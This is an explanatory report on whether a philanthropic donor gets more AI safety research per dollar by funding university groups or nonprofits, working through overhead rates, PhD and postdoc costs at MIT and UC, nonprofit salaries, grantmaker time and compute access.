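# Cost-effectiveness of funding university versus nonprofit AI safety research

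## The choice a funder faces and how to measure it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. AI companies do much of it on their own models. Professors and their students also do it at universities, as do salaried researchers at nonprofits independent of universities and AI companies. Philanthropic donors fund both universities and nonprofits, and must judge where a given sum adds more useful research.

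A donor with $1 million could fund a professor who wants to bring more students and a postdoc into a safety project, or a nonprofit that wants to hire more researchers. The sum is realistic, since the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026).

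The field's largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), commits much larger amounts. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building (programs that bring people into the field): $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient Giving funds, gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million, probably because it counts more kinds of AI safety work.

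### Who does the work

A professor usually leads a university research group. PhD students do much of the daily research while learning how to do it, and they stay for several years. Postdocs already hold a doctorate and work on short contracts, often hoping to become professors. The university employs the professor and the postdocs, and it formally receives the grant. To pay for buildings, administration and services, it also adds overhead (indirect costs) to the project's direct costs.

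The professor largely decides what the group studies, within the terms of the grant. Students also have some say, and they need publishable results that can form a thesis. A donor who pays for "safety research" in such a group may therefore get a project that is a compromise between what interests the donor and what conference reviewers find novel.

In a nonprofit, research scientists design and lead projects, engineers build the software and run the experiments, and operations staff handle hiring, payroll and accounts. The nonprofit employs all of them, and its leadership sets the agenda. It can move five people onto a new problem within a week, which a professor can't easily do with five students partway through their theses. But a nonprofit that depends on one donor has good reason to work on research that donor likes.

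Donors can narrow the gap through the terms they set. 80,000 Hours lists the usual ones: an unrestricted grant, money for only part of the work, or a promise of more if the group reaches certain milestones.

### Value per dollar

A simple ratio puts the two options on one scale:

> value per dollar = (researcher-years × quality and relevance × counterfactual share + training + influence) ÷ (money + the funder's staff time)

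A researcher-year is one person's full-time research for one year, so a student who spends half the week teaching supplies half of one. Quality and relevance is a weight that converts these raw years into standard ones, where a standard year is a year of an experienced research scientist's work on a problem that matters for safety. The counterfactual share is the part of the work that would not have happened without the grant. Training is the research that people later do elsewhere because of training the grant paid for. Influence is change in what others do, such as a company adopting a method or a regulator relying on a finding. Money is the whole grant, including overhead, and staff time is the hours the funder spends finding, checking and monitoring the grant.

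Training and influence have to be measured in the same unit as the other terms, and they too count only what the grant added. Compute (the processors, cloud time and paid model access used in experiments) has no term of its own but affects the result in two ways. Spending on compute leaves less money for people, and a researcher with too little compute may have to run a less relevant experiment.

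The following numbers are invented. They leave out staff time for the moment.

| | University group | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one researcher-year | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Researcher-years from $1 million | 10 | 4 |
| Quality and relevance | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual share | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Research added, in standard years | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Training and influence, in standard years | 1.5 | 0.25 |
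| Total, in standard years | 3.5 | 3.25 |

A researcher-year in the university costs 40% as much as one in the nonprofit. But counting each university year as 0.4 standard years cancels that advantage, since ten university years and four nonprofit years both come to four standard years. Which grant is more cost-effective then depends on the counterfactual share. If half of the students' safety research would have gone ahead on other money, the university grant adds only two standard years, at $500,000 each, while the nonprofit grant adds three, at about $333,000 each.

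Including training then puts the university narrowly ahead again. If its entry for training and influence were below 1.25 instead of 1.5, the nonprofit would come out ahead. A donor could reach either answer with numbers that nobody could show to be wrong, which is the main difficulty with this comparison.

Perhaps for that reason, few grantmakers in the field decide this way. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety grantmaking as less quantitative than other philanthropy of its kind. It says grantmakers combine rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the record of similar grants, and reserve explicit estimates for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference. The ratio does not replace that judgment, but it lets two people who disagree about a grant find out whether they disagree about, for example, the students' ability or who else would have funded the work.

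The quality weight also has to be an average over failures and successes. An AI safety fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the fund's approach as "hits-based", meaning that it accepts a high risk of failure when success would be very valuable. A project with a one-in-ten chance of being worth 20 standard years, and otherwise worth nothing, counts as two standard years. A donor who makes a single $1 million grant should expect to see nothing from it, even if it was a good grant.

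### The funder's own time

Staff time looks like a rounding error. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, put the grants of Coefficient Giving's technical safety team at $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, with three grant investigators, or roughly $47 million for each. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. At 230 working days a year, those two rates leave between about two and eight days for a $1 million grant. The salary for eight days is a tiny fraction of the grant. (Both men were recruiting colleagues when they wrote, so they had a reason to make the job look powerful.)

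If grantmakers are scarcer than money, however, salary is the wrong measure of what a grantmaker's time is worth. Muehlhauser reports that when his organization hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually sit in an account for another year. The delay matters because, as Coefficient Giving argues, organizations need time to hire and expand, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

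Suppose a grantmaker gives out $46 million a year, or $200,000 per working day, and money that waits a year loses a fifth of its value (an assumed figure). Each day of the grantmaker's time is then worth $40,000. Including that time, a $1 million grant costs $1.2 million if it takes five days and $1.6 million if it takes fifteen, so the slower grant has to achieve a third more to be equally cost-effective.

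This doesn't favor universities or nonprofits as such. Muehlhauser says that creating a new grantee, where the funder spots a gap, recruits a founder and helps set up the organization, takes far more staff capacity per dollar than handling applications or renewals. A known professor who answers an open call may take little staff time to assess, while a nonprofit that does not exist yet takes a lot. A large renewal probably takes the least staff time per dollar. Coefficient Giving reports that two of its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit. Hardly any professor's group could absorb that much, so a very large funder that is short of staff will lean toward nonprofits even if students are better value per dollar granted. This reason doesn't apply to the donor with $1 million.

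### The next dollar

An organization's average cost-effectiveness is everything it has achieved divided by everything it has spent. Its marginal cost-effectiveness is what the next dollar would add. Only marginal cost-effectiveness matters to someone deciding on a new grant, and it can differ greatly from the average. A nonprofit with twenty researchers and an excellent record may have nobody free to supervise another, so the next $1 million would go into its reserves. A professor with a middling record may have just turned away a superb applicant because there was no money for a stipend. *Our grantmaking process* applies the same rule by considering how a group might use additional funding "instead of looking solely at the cost-effectiveness of existing work".

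The next dollar normally achieves less than the average one, because donors take the best opportunities first. The clearest public statements of this come from global health, where funders do more calculations. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) acknowledged on Coefficient Giving's behalf that more funding lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of grants by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026) reports that both organizations had already lowered their thresholds that year, GiveWell from 8 to 6 times its benchmark and Coefficient Giving from 2,000 to 1,000 times its own. A proposal that narrowly missed the old threshold would meet the new one.

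Whether AI safety behaves the same way is less clear. Mendel says that his team tripled in size and roughly tripled its grants while the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same, at both the top and the bottom. He attributes this to grantmakers prompting better proposals as well as choosing among those they receive, and to new grantmakers whose expertise opens areas the team had neglected. This is plausible for a young field, but Mendel is estimating the impact of his own team's grants, and he gives no measurements that would let an outsider check the estimate.

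A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, said he could name five well-known organizations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why that was so if money is so plentiful. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave general reasons. Some groups want a wider range of funders. For others, the extra spending would do some good but falls below the funding bar "on the current margin". Some received money recently, and some are waiting in a queue that nobody has time to work through.

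These reasons have different implications for the donor with $1 million. A group in the queue could be an excellent buy, while the larger funder considers a group below its bar a poor one, but the two look alike from outside. 80,000 Hours calls this danger adverse selection, meaning that other funders may have passed over a proposal for good reasons. A donor can at least ask any applicant, whether a professor or a nonprofit, which funders have already declined and why.

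### Whose costs count

The ratio above includes only the funder's spending, but the cost to society also includes what others contribute. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a professor earning $200,000 a year spends a fifth of their time on the project for two years, and the university pays their salary. The university then contributes $80,000 of work that doesn't appear in the funder's accounts. The students may contribute far more if they live on stipends when they could earn several times as much at a company. Nonprofit staff who left an AI company for lower pay make the same kind of contribution.

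A funder who counts only their own spending treats resources that others pay for as free. This is mostly the right approach for a donor who wants the most research from a fixed budget, and it makes universities look more cost-effective because they typically contribute a professor's salary, buildings and public money. But it is misleading when those resources would otherwise have gone to something the donor also values. If a professor who already works on safety drops a good project to supervise the one the donor funds, the calculation should include the loss of the first project.

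### Institutions in between

The two categories overlap. A university center can use donors' money to hire full-time scientists and engineers who write no thesis and follow a director's agenda. The university employs them and takes overhead, but they otherwise resemble nonprofit staff. A nonprofit can take on PhD students for a summer or a year, and so provide training that people usually credit to universities.

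Some nonprofits do no research and act as regrantors, which receive a large grant and pass it on in smaller ones. The Alignment Project works this way. Business Today reports that OpenAI gave it $7.5 million, that a government institute oversees project selection and that a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the money. The research covers fields such as cryptography, game theory and computational complexity, in which most specialists work at universities, so a donation to a nonprofit can end up paying a postdoc's salary.

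New organizations are even harder to classify. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up an AI safety institute with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. According to *Open Thread 451* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to grow to 30 to 100 by September 2027. Most of them would presumably come from university departments, so the universities would lose part of what the institute gains. Mendel reports that a researcher, Jason Gross, asked for $10,000 for computing time and, after several conversations, received $1 million together with a colleague for a more ambitious project. The two went on to found Theorem, a startup that works on mathematical proofs that software is correct, so the money ended up in neither a university nor a charity. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high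 without the grant.

A donor can learn little from whether a hybrid organization is labeled a university or a nonprofit. The donor can still estimate the ratio by asking who employs the researchers, who can change their topic, what the researchers would do without the money, and where they are likely to go next.

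## What a researcher costs in each setting

A PhD student's stipend is about half to two thirds of what the student costs a donor. The rest is tuition and overhead, which depend on who gives the money and how. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a convenient example because it publishes almost every line of the budget, but it isn't typical because it is an expensive private university.

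### A PhD student at MIT

MIT's *FAQ* on graduate support lists a stipend of $51,226 for a doctoral research assistant (a student paid to do research rather than teach) for the twelve months from June 2025, and a high range of up to $58,910. Individual programs vary a little. Harvard-MIT Health Sciences and Technology's *Application Forms for Financial Support* lists $4,482 a month for the same year, about 5% above MIT's general rate.

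Nine months' tuition at MIT cost $64,310 in 2025–26, according to MIT's *Graduate Tuition & Aid*. A professor's grant pays 45% of that and MIT pays the other 55%, with the same split for gifts that the professor brings in, according to MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026). MIT's *Schedule of Fees 2026-2027* (2026) lists summer 2026 tuition at $23,055, but the grant pays none of it for research students who take no courses, because MIT covers it from other resources.

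Benefits add nothing to the grant's direct cost either. MIT pays the $4,572 health insurance premium of a student with a full-year research appointment, and its *Employee Benefits (EB) Rates* exempts research assistants from the percentage of salaries that MIT charges grants for employee benefits. The direct cost to the grant is therefore the stipend plus $28,939 of tuition, or $80,165.

US universities also charge overhead, at a rate they negotiate with the federal government. MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* gives a rate of 62% for 2025–26, which MIT charges to federal agencies and to companies that sponsor research. On federal awards, MIT applies the rate only to "modified total direct costs", which exclude tuition, equipment, rent and most of the money passed on to other institutions. For a student, the overhead is therefore 62% of the stipend, or $31,760.

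Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits a university's overhead to 10% of total direct costs. In its example, a $110 grant covers $100 of direct costs and $10 of overhead. Tuition counts as a direct cost under this policy, so the two percentages apply to different sums. The maximum overhead on $80,165 of direct costs is about $8,017.

| MIT PhD student, 2025–26 | Gift, no overhead | 10% of all direct costs | 62% of the stipend |
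|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $51,226 | $51,226 | $51,226 |
| Tuition charged to the grant | $28,939 | $28,939 | $28,939 |
| Overhead | $0 | $8,017 | $31,760 |
| Total | $80,165 | $88,182 | $111,925 |

An older cost sheet from Harvard-MIT Health Sciences and Technology (2024) supports the middle column. It shows what a professor pays for an off-campus student at a 10% fee, using 2024–25 stipends. Two terms at $36,830 each and a summer at $14,325 come to $87,985.

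A rate of 62% sounds as though the university keeps most of the money, but it takes 28% of the student's grant, because the rate applies to the stipend alone. For any student or postdoc the calculation is

> cost to the donor = direct costs + (overhead rate × the part of direct costs the rate applies to)

Differences between universities' negotiated rates matter little here, because each percentage point adds $512 to the MIT student's cost. The University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025) lists latest rates from 56.5% at Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz to 64% at San Francisco, with Berkeley at 60.5%. Going from the lowest of these rates to the highest would add less than $4,000 to the MIT student's cost, while going from the federal rate to Coefficient Giving's cap saves almost $24,000.

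Some laboratories add their own charge. Woodbury's *Interdepartmental Laboratory Allocation Rates FY2027* lists an approved rate of 9.9% of salaries and wages for CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. This would add about $5,100 if it applies to the student's stipend. A donor may want to ask whether such a charge falls inside the 10% cap or counts as a direct cost.

### Who pays the difference

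When a funder pays less than the negotiated overhead rate, the university still has to heat and staff the building. MIT's *Under-recovery of F&A Costs* (2025) states that these are real costs, which MIT never waives on sponsored research. A central allocation and the department's own funds cover the shortfall. The professor has to request that money before submitting the proposal, and the department head decides whether to approve it. One student on a capped grant leaves a gap of $23,743 a year, which a department may hardly notice. Ten students leave a gap of about $237,000, which may be large enough for the department head to consider who the funder is.

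The full subsidy is larger. MIT contributes $35,371 of tuition, the $4,572 health premium and the $23,743 of missing overhead, or about $63,700 a year, for a student who costs the donor $88,182. The donor therefore pays 58% of the total at MIT's own prices, and would pay a smaller share if the total included summer tuition or the professor's time.

That subsidy saves the donor real money, but it may cost the university less than $63,700. MIT sets its own tuition, and a fourth-year student who takes no courses costs it far less than $64,310 to teach. The negotiated overhead rate is an average, and one more student in a building with a spare desk adds much less than $31,760 to the university's bills.

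Funding a graduate student may also become more expensive. The Tech's *Re* (2026), a letter replying to criticism of MIT's austerity, describes a rise in the tax on MIT's endowment from 1.4% to 8.0%, which strains the central budget that helps pay graduate students' stipends and benefits. MIT cut its central funding for the tuition subsidy by 4% in fiscal 2026, plans further cuts through 2028 and expects schools and departments to make up the difference. It has promised not to ask professors for more in the meantime. If the tuition subsidy disappeared, the student in the middle column would cost $127,000 instead of $88,182.

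In 2025, several federal agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, tried to reduce the overhead they pay universities (Attain Partners, 2026). This adds to the risk, because a university that recovers less from the government has less money to cover the shortfall on a private grant.

### Gifts and exceptions

A donor can sometimes avoid overhead entirely by making a gift. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told applicants in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) that if their institution waives overhead on gifts, it may be able to meet its 10% overhead limit by sending the money through the gift office. For the MIT student, an overhead-free gift would save $8,017 a year compared with a capped grant.

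However, the university has to agree that the money is a gift. A training presentation by MIT (2017) quotes a court's definition of a gift as coming from "detached and disinterested generosity", and raises awkward cases such as naming rights, ceremonial dinners and restrictions on use. It comments on the legal test, "Good luck, you are on your own!" A donor who wants milestones and reports before the second payment will probably find it hard to call the money a gift.

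The cost also depends on who receives the money. The 55% tuition subsidy still applies to a gift that a professor brings in, but MIT tells gift-funded institutional programs to budget for full tuition. Even with no overhead, the same student would cost $115,536 in such a program, $27,000 more than on a capped grant to a professor.

Other universities make exceptions for particular awards. Harvard's *Indirect Costs* accepts a funder's limit on overhead for early-career awards if the professor is untenured and within ten years of the PhD, and the call for proposals is specifically for early-career researchers. In those cases, Harvard requires neither a waiver nor a "direct charge of other costs". The mention of direct charges suggests that, in other cases, a university can respond to a low overhead rate by moving costs into the project's direct budget. A donor comparing two universities would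 therefore need to compare total costs, not just overhead.

### A public university for contrast

The University of California (UC) charges less tuition but counts more items in a student's package. *Understanding Graduate Student Employee Total Compensation* (UC, 2026) gives the example of a student researcher at Irvine who is at the top of the pay scale and from outside California. The student earns $52,212 for 20 hours of work a week. The package also includes $13,140 in tuition, $15,102 in nonresident tuition, $3,418 in fees and $6,847 in health insurance, for a total of $90,719, excluding the family benefits in UC's example.

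A California resident at the bottom of the scale costs much less. The University of California's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale* sets pay at $2,995.63 a month from October 2025, or $35,948 a year, and the whole package at Irvine would come to about $59,400. If the donor's grant pays for everything and overhead is 10%, UC students cost between about $65,000 and $100,000. UC Agriculture and Natural Resources' *Assessment Rates* lists a 1.9% benefits charge on pay for UC Davis students, which adds less than $1,000. MIT's $88,182 falls inside that range, so private tuition makes less difference than its list price suggests.

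Students are also getting more expensive. UC reports that its minimum rate for student researchers rose about 63% in three years, and the lowest point on the scale rose another 6% in October 2026. A budget written in 2022 would now be far too low.

### A postdoc

A donor pays no tuition for a postdoc. At MIT, the salary usually comes from a grant the professor has won, and the postdoc's research has to fit that grant's aims (MIT, 2026). MIT's *Postdoctoral Salary and Health Insurance Rates* lists a minimum salary of $71,000 from July 2025. Benefits at 23.7% bring the direct cost to $87,827. Overhead raises the total to $96,610 at a 10% rate and to $142,280 at 62%.

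Overhead makes a bigger difference for a postdoc than for a student because the federal rate applies to all of a postdoc's salary and benefits. A postdoc costs $8,400 more than a student at a 10% overhead rate and more than $30,000 more at 62%.

Waitz (2025), in *Minimum salary/stipend for postdocs*, announced a new MIT minimum of $73,308 from July 2026, and MIT's provisional benefits rate for that year is 27.2%. These raise the cost of a postdoc at 10% overhead to about $102,600. Waitz also encourages professors to pay more where competition calls for it, and AI is an obvious case. Other universities start lower. The University of Oregon's *Postdoctoral Scholar Annual NIH Salary Increase* reproduces the NIH scale, which in July 2025 ranged from $62,232 for a new postdoc to $75,564 for someone with seven years' experience.

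### From a person to a researcher-year

PhD students aren't full-time researchers at first because they take courses, and many also teach at some point. UC limits paid student work to 20 hours a week, but counting its student researchers as half-time would usually understate their research time, because the thesis research they do outside paid hours is often the same research they are paid to do.

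Suppose a PhD student spends 50% of the first year on research, then 60%, 85%, 90% and 90% in the next four. If these guesses, which average 75%, are about right, the stage of the PhD affects research time more than the choice of university does. A grant covering the first two years buys 1.1 researcher-years for two years of stipend, while the same grant for the last two years buys 1.8. A donor who funds a good fourth-year student whose fellowship has run out gets one of the cheapest researcher-years available.

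Supervision costs the donor little, since the university pays most of the professor's salary. But grants often pay part of the professor's summer salary and the student's travel, so the estimates below add an assumed $10,000 a year for each student or postdoc. That raises the yearly cost of the MIT student to $99,182 at 10% overhead and that of the postdoc to $107,610. If the postdoc spends 90% of the time on research and the rest on job applications and helping students, a full researcher-year from the postdoc costs about $120,000. A full researcher-year from the student costs about $132,000.

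With capped overhead, a postdoc at the minimum salary costs slightly less than a student for the same amount of research time, and is already trained. At the 62% overhead rate, the student costs slightly less, at $171,000 compared with $176,000 for the postdoc. A donor who wants research soon and pays capped overhead has little reason to prefer students on cost grounds.

Open Philanthropy expected a single project to last between six months and two years, but a US PhD usually takes five years or more. If the student's costs grow at 3.25% a year, as MIT's stipend did in 2025, five years at capped overhead cost about $529,000, so a $1 million gift doesn't quite cover five years for two students. A professor who uses a two-year grant to admit a new student has to find funding for the other three years elsewhere, an obligation that the donor's budget doesn't include.

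### A researcher at a nonprofit

A nonprofit's donors pay for everything, including the managers, the accountant and the rent. Coefficient Giving's 10% rule names only universities and community colleges. Its 2025 call offered existing nonprofits "general support", which covers such costs without dividing them into direct and indirect.

The amounts in the next table are assumptions, not figures from any organization's accounts. The benefits rates of 20% to 25% are close to what UC and MIT charge for postdocs. The low case has one manager or operations employee for every five researchers, at $120,000 with benefits. The middle case has one for every three, at $180,000, and the high case has one for every two, at $250,000.

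| Nonprofit researcher, one year (assumed) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $120,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $24,000 | $50,000 | $87,500 |
| Office, equipment and travel | $10,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Share of managers and operations staff | $24,000 | $60,000 | $125,000 |
| Total | $178,000 | $335,000 | $602,500 |

A donor can replace these numbers with actual figures. US charities such as Redwood Research file a public tax return each year, Form 990, which shows total pay, the salaries of the best-paid staff and the number of employees. The form is often more than a year old by the time anyone reads it. It also counts everyone who worked there at any point in the year, so dividing spending by that count understates the cost per person at a fast-growing nonprofit. The size of a large grant is an even worse guide, because the money may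 also pay for computing and future hires.

Jacob Tsimerman's institute is one case where both the funding and the hiring plan are public. If it hires 20 mathematicians, the middle of its first target, its initial $10 million comes to $500,000 per mathematician per year if the money lasts one year, or $250,000 if it lasts two. Both figures fall within the table's range, but the range is so wide that this is weak support for it.

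A nonprofit researcher would cost the donor more than a postdoc even at a postdoc's salary. Suppose a nonprofit paid MIT's minimum of $71,000 with MIT's benefits rate, and spent the middle column's $85,000 per researcher on its office and support staff. Each researcher would cost $172,827, or $65,000 more than a postdoc on a capped grant. That $65,000 comes from who pays for the building and the managers, and it is a little under 30% of the total gap between the postdoc and the middle nonprofit researcher. Higher pay accounts for the rest.

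Universities don't necessarily run buildings and administration much more cheaply than nonprofits do. MIT's full overhead on a postdoc is $54,453, excluding the professor who supervises the work, while the nonprofit's $85,000 includes supervising managers. The difference between a nonprofit's spending on operations staff and a university's 10% mostly reflects how each divides similar total costs, rather than waste at one or thrift at the other.

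A university center that hires professional staff loses much of its price advantage. UC's agriculture division proposed a benefits rate of 50.5% for salaried staff in 2025–26, compared with 20% for postdocs. At that rate, an engineer with a $150,000 salary costs $225,750 before overhead and about $248,000 with 10% overhead, which is well within the nonprofit range.

### Why nonprofit pay is rising

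Nonprofits recruit many of the same people as AI companies, which can offer high salaries and shares in a fast-growing business. Someone who can run large experiments on language models doesn't have to accept a typical charity salary. In 2026 Coefficient Giving described encouraging its strongest grantees to consider spending more, including on "higher salaries to compete for top talent". It also hopes that staff at leading AI companies will leave to start new organizations. It doesn't say how large the raises are, but a funder of its size can push up pay in such a small field.

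Raising pay to attract one more person can cost far more than that person's salary. A nonprofit might have ten researchers on $200,000 each and find that an eleventh will come only for $250,000. If it raises everyone's pay to match, its salary bill grows by $750,000, or about $940,000 with benefits. If it raised nobody else's pay, the new hire would cost $312,500 with benefits. A $1 million grant could therefore raise a nonprofit's budget considerably and its research output very little. This calculation is too pessimistic if some of the ten would have left without a raise, because the money also keeps them.

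A professor has much less room to compete on pay. MIT caps pay for doctoral research assistants at 15% above the standard stipend, and UC uses a fixed six-point scale. Extra money in a university therefore tends to pay for more people rather than higher pay. Universities can still lose talent to companies, since the strongest candidate may not apply or may leave halfway through the PhD, and the cost of a researcher-year doesn't reflect that loss.

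### Researcher-years for $1 million

The last table combines the budgets with the time people spend on research. Student and postdoc costs include the extra $10,000 for travel and the professor, plus overhead. For postdocs, the upper cost assumes a $100,000 salary, and the main estimate uses MIT's 2025 minimum. The main estimate for UC uses the midpoint of its cost range. None of the costs include computing.

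| | Donor's cost per person per year | Time on research | Researcher-years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT student, 10% overhead | $99,000 | 75% (50–90%) | 7.6 (5.0–9.1) |
| MIT student, 62% rate | $128,000 | 75% (50–90%) | 5.9 (3.9–7.0) |
| UC student, 10% overhead | $76,000–$111,000 | 75% (50–90%) | 8.0 (4.5–11.8) |
| MIT postdoc, 10% overhead | $108,000–$147,000 | 90% (80–100%) | 8.4 (5.4–9.3) |
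| MIT postdoc, 62% rate | $158,000–$217,000 | 90% (80–100%) | 5.7 (3.7–6.3) |
| Nonprofit researcher (assumed) | $178,000–$602,500; middle $335,000 | 90% (80–100%) | 2.7 (1.3–5.6) |

On the main estimates, a capped university grant pays for about three times as much research time as a grant to a nonprofit. A company that pays the full federal rate gets about twice as much. Each range combines all the favorable assumptions at one end and all the unfavorable ones at the other, so its extremes are unlikely. The ranges still overlap, so a lean nonprofit that pays $120,000 can provide more research time per dollar than a professor who spends the grant on first-year students.

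The university rows are based mostly on published prices, and their main uncertainty is how students spend their time. The nonprofit row is based on assumed salaries, which a donor can check by asking for a budget. With the middle figures, a year of a nonprofit researcher's work has to be worth about 2.8 years of an MIT student's research on a capped grant to be equally cost-effective. At a low-end nonprofit, where a researcher costs $178,000 a year in all, it has to be worth 1.5 years.

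## Computing power and access to models

Students get less done without processors or access to the models worth studying, so the cost of a useful year of research includes compute as well as labor. Compute costs roughly the same whoever buys it, so the low cost of student labor matters less on projects that need more compute.

### Adding compute to the price

Most AI experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs). *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists a machine with four A100s, GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2020, at $85,000, or $17,000 a year over five years before electricity and repairs. Reserving eight A100s from Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000, or about $65,000 a year for every four GPUs.

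The table adds the same amount of compute to one full researcher-year for the MIT student on a capped grant and for the middle nonprofit researcher. The university total includes an assumed 10% overhead on the compute too, which Coefficient Giving's policy would allow.

| Compute per researcher-year | MIT student | Nonprofit researcher (assumed) | Nonprofit cost ÷ student cost |
|---|---|---|---|
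| $0 | $132,000 | $372,000 | 2.8 |
| $10,000 | $143,000 | $382,000 | 2.7 |
| $50,000 | $187,000 | $422,000 | 2.3 |
| $100,000 | $242,000 | $472,000 | 1.9 |
| $200,000 | $352,000 | $572,000 | 1.6 |

If a year of the nonprofit researcher's work is worth 2.5 years of the student's (a quality weight of 0.4 for the student), the student is more cost-effective only if the project needs less than about $24,000 of compute a year. Four A100s could cost more or less than that, depending on whether the group buys or rents them.

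This calculation assumes the donor pays for all compute. Many universities let students use shared GPUs at no charge to the grant, while a nonprofit has to buy or rent its own. If the university supplied $50,000 of compute for free, the nonprofit researcher would cost 3.2 times as much as the student. The university's cost advantage is therefore larger for a project that fits on the department's machines than for one that needs no compute. The advantage shrinks once the student needs more compute than the department has.

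Buying compute is also less worthwhile for researchers who cost less to fund. Adding $50,000 of compute raises the cost of the student's year by 42% and the nonprofit researcher's year by 13%, and in each case the purchase is worthwhile only if it improves the work by a larger percentage than it raises the cost. Donors can therefore expect a sensible nonprofit to spend more on compute per person than a sensible professor, even if both work on the same problem.

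### What academics have

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined how far academics lag behind companies in computing power. Of the 650 notable AI models it studied, academic labs built about 65% of the top quarter by compute, relative to their time, in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The paper also compared the hardware behind 2,333 papers at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Academics' falling share of large models matters less for safety research, because hardly any safety project trains a very large model from scratch.

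In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and 41% could not link several machines together for one large job. They recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so frustrated researchers may have been more likely to answer.

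The study also measured how long training takes on such hardware. The original developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Four A100 GPUs would need 18 days with well-chosen settings. For a version with 6.9 billion parameters, they would need 170 days, which is too long for almost any student project.

More recent data suggest that the typical number of GPUs used per paper has barely changed, while each GPU has become more powerful. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted by eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, and most projects in every year used between one and eight. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*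 (2026) covers language-processing papers up to 2025. Among those that gave enough detail, median capacity rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, almost exactly what four A100 GPUs provide. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

These figures probably understate how much computing power research takes. About half of the 2025 papers did not report both the type and number of GPUs. When Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, partly for experiments they left out. Both datasets also include papers from companies, so they do not cover academics alone. For academics' cloud budgets, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relies on a 2024 survey with the same 85% figure, which suggests that no larger survey has repeated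 the question.

The newer work also weakens the idea that company researchers always use far more compute. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU use between academic and industry papers, although industry dominated at the highest levels of use. The comparison covers only published papers, so it may miss companies' largest experiments.

More compute tends to accompany more citations, but richer institutions also have better-known researchers and wider networks, so a donor can't infer from the correlation that extra GPUs would improve a given group's work. Access to compute varies widely within academia. Stanford's cluster for researchers affiliated with its institute for human-centered AI has 40 H100s, the successor to the A100, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. A professor at a liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college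 had four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer. By comparison, State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 200,000 GPUs in a single company cluster, Colossus 1.

### Which research needs which access

Four GPUs are plenty for some kinds of safety research and useless for others. The table sorts the work by what it needs, based on a judgment about typical projects. Individual groups will differ.

| Research | What it needs | University or nonprofit | Compared with an AI company |
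|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Little or no compute | University at least as good | Little disadvantage |
| Small open-weight models | One to eight GPUs | About equal | Little disadvantage |
| Large open-weight models | Many linked GPUs, and engineers to run them | Usually nonprofit | Behind |
| Paid use of company models | A budget for usage | About equal | Can't see inside the model |
| Company internals | Unreleased models, training data, usage logs | Neither, without an agreement | Far behind |

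The theoretical topics in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals include why trained models generalize well or badly to new situations. A mathematician can work on this question with a laptop, and universities employ most of the relevant specialists.

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download, inspect and retrain the models. These models suit topics on the same list such as activation monitoring (reading a model's internal signals to catch harmful behavior) and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge). Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others. A student can do a lot with a small model. Larger models need several linked machines, and Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running these takes dedicated engineers, whom academic groups often lack because PhD students mostly work alone or in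 small teams. A nonprofit that employs engineers has an advantage, though a university center that hires them can match it.

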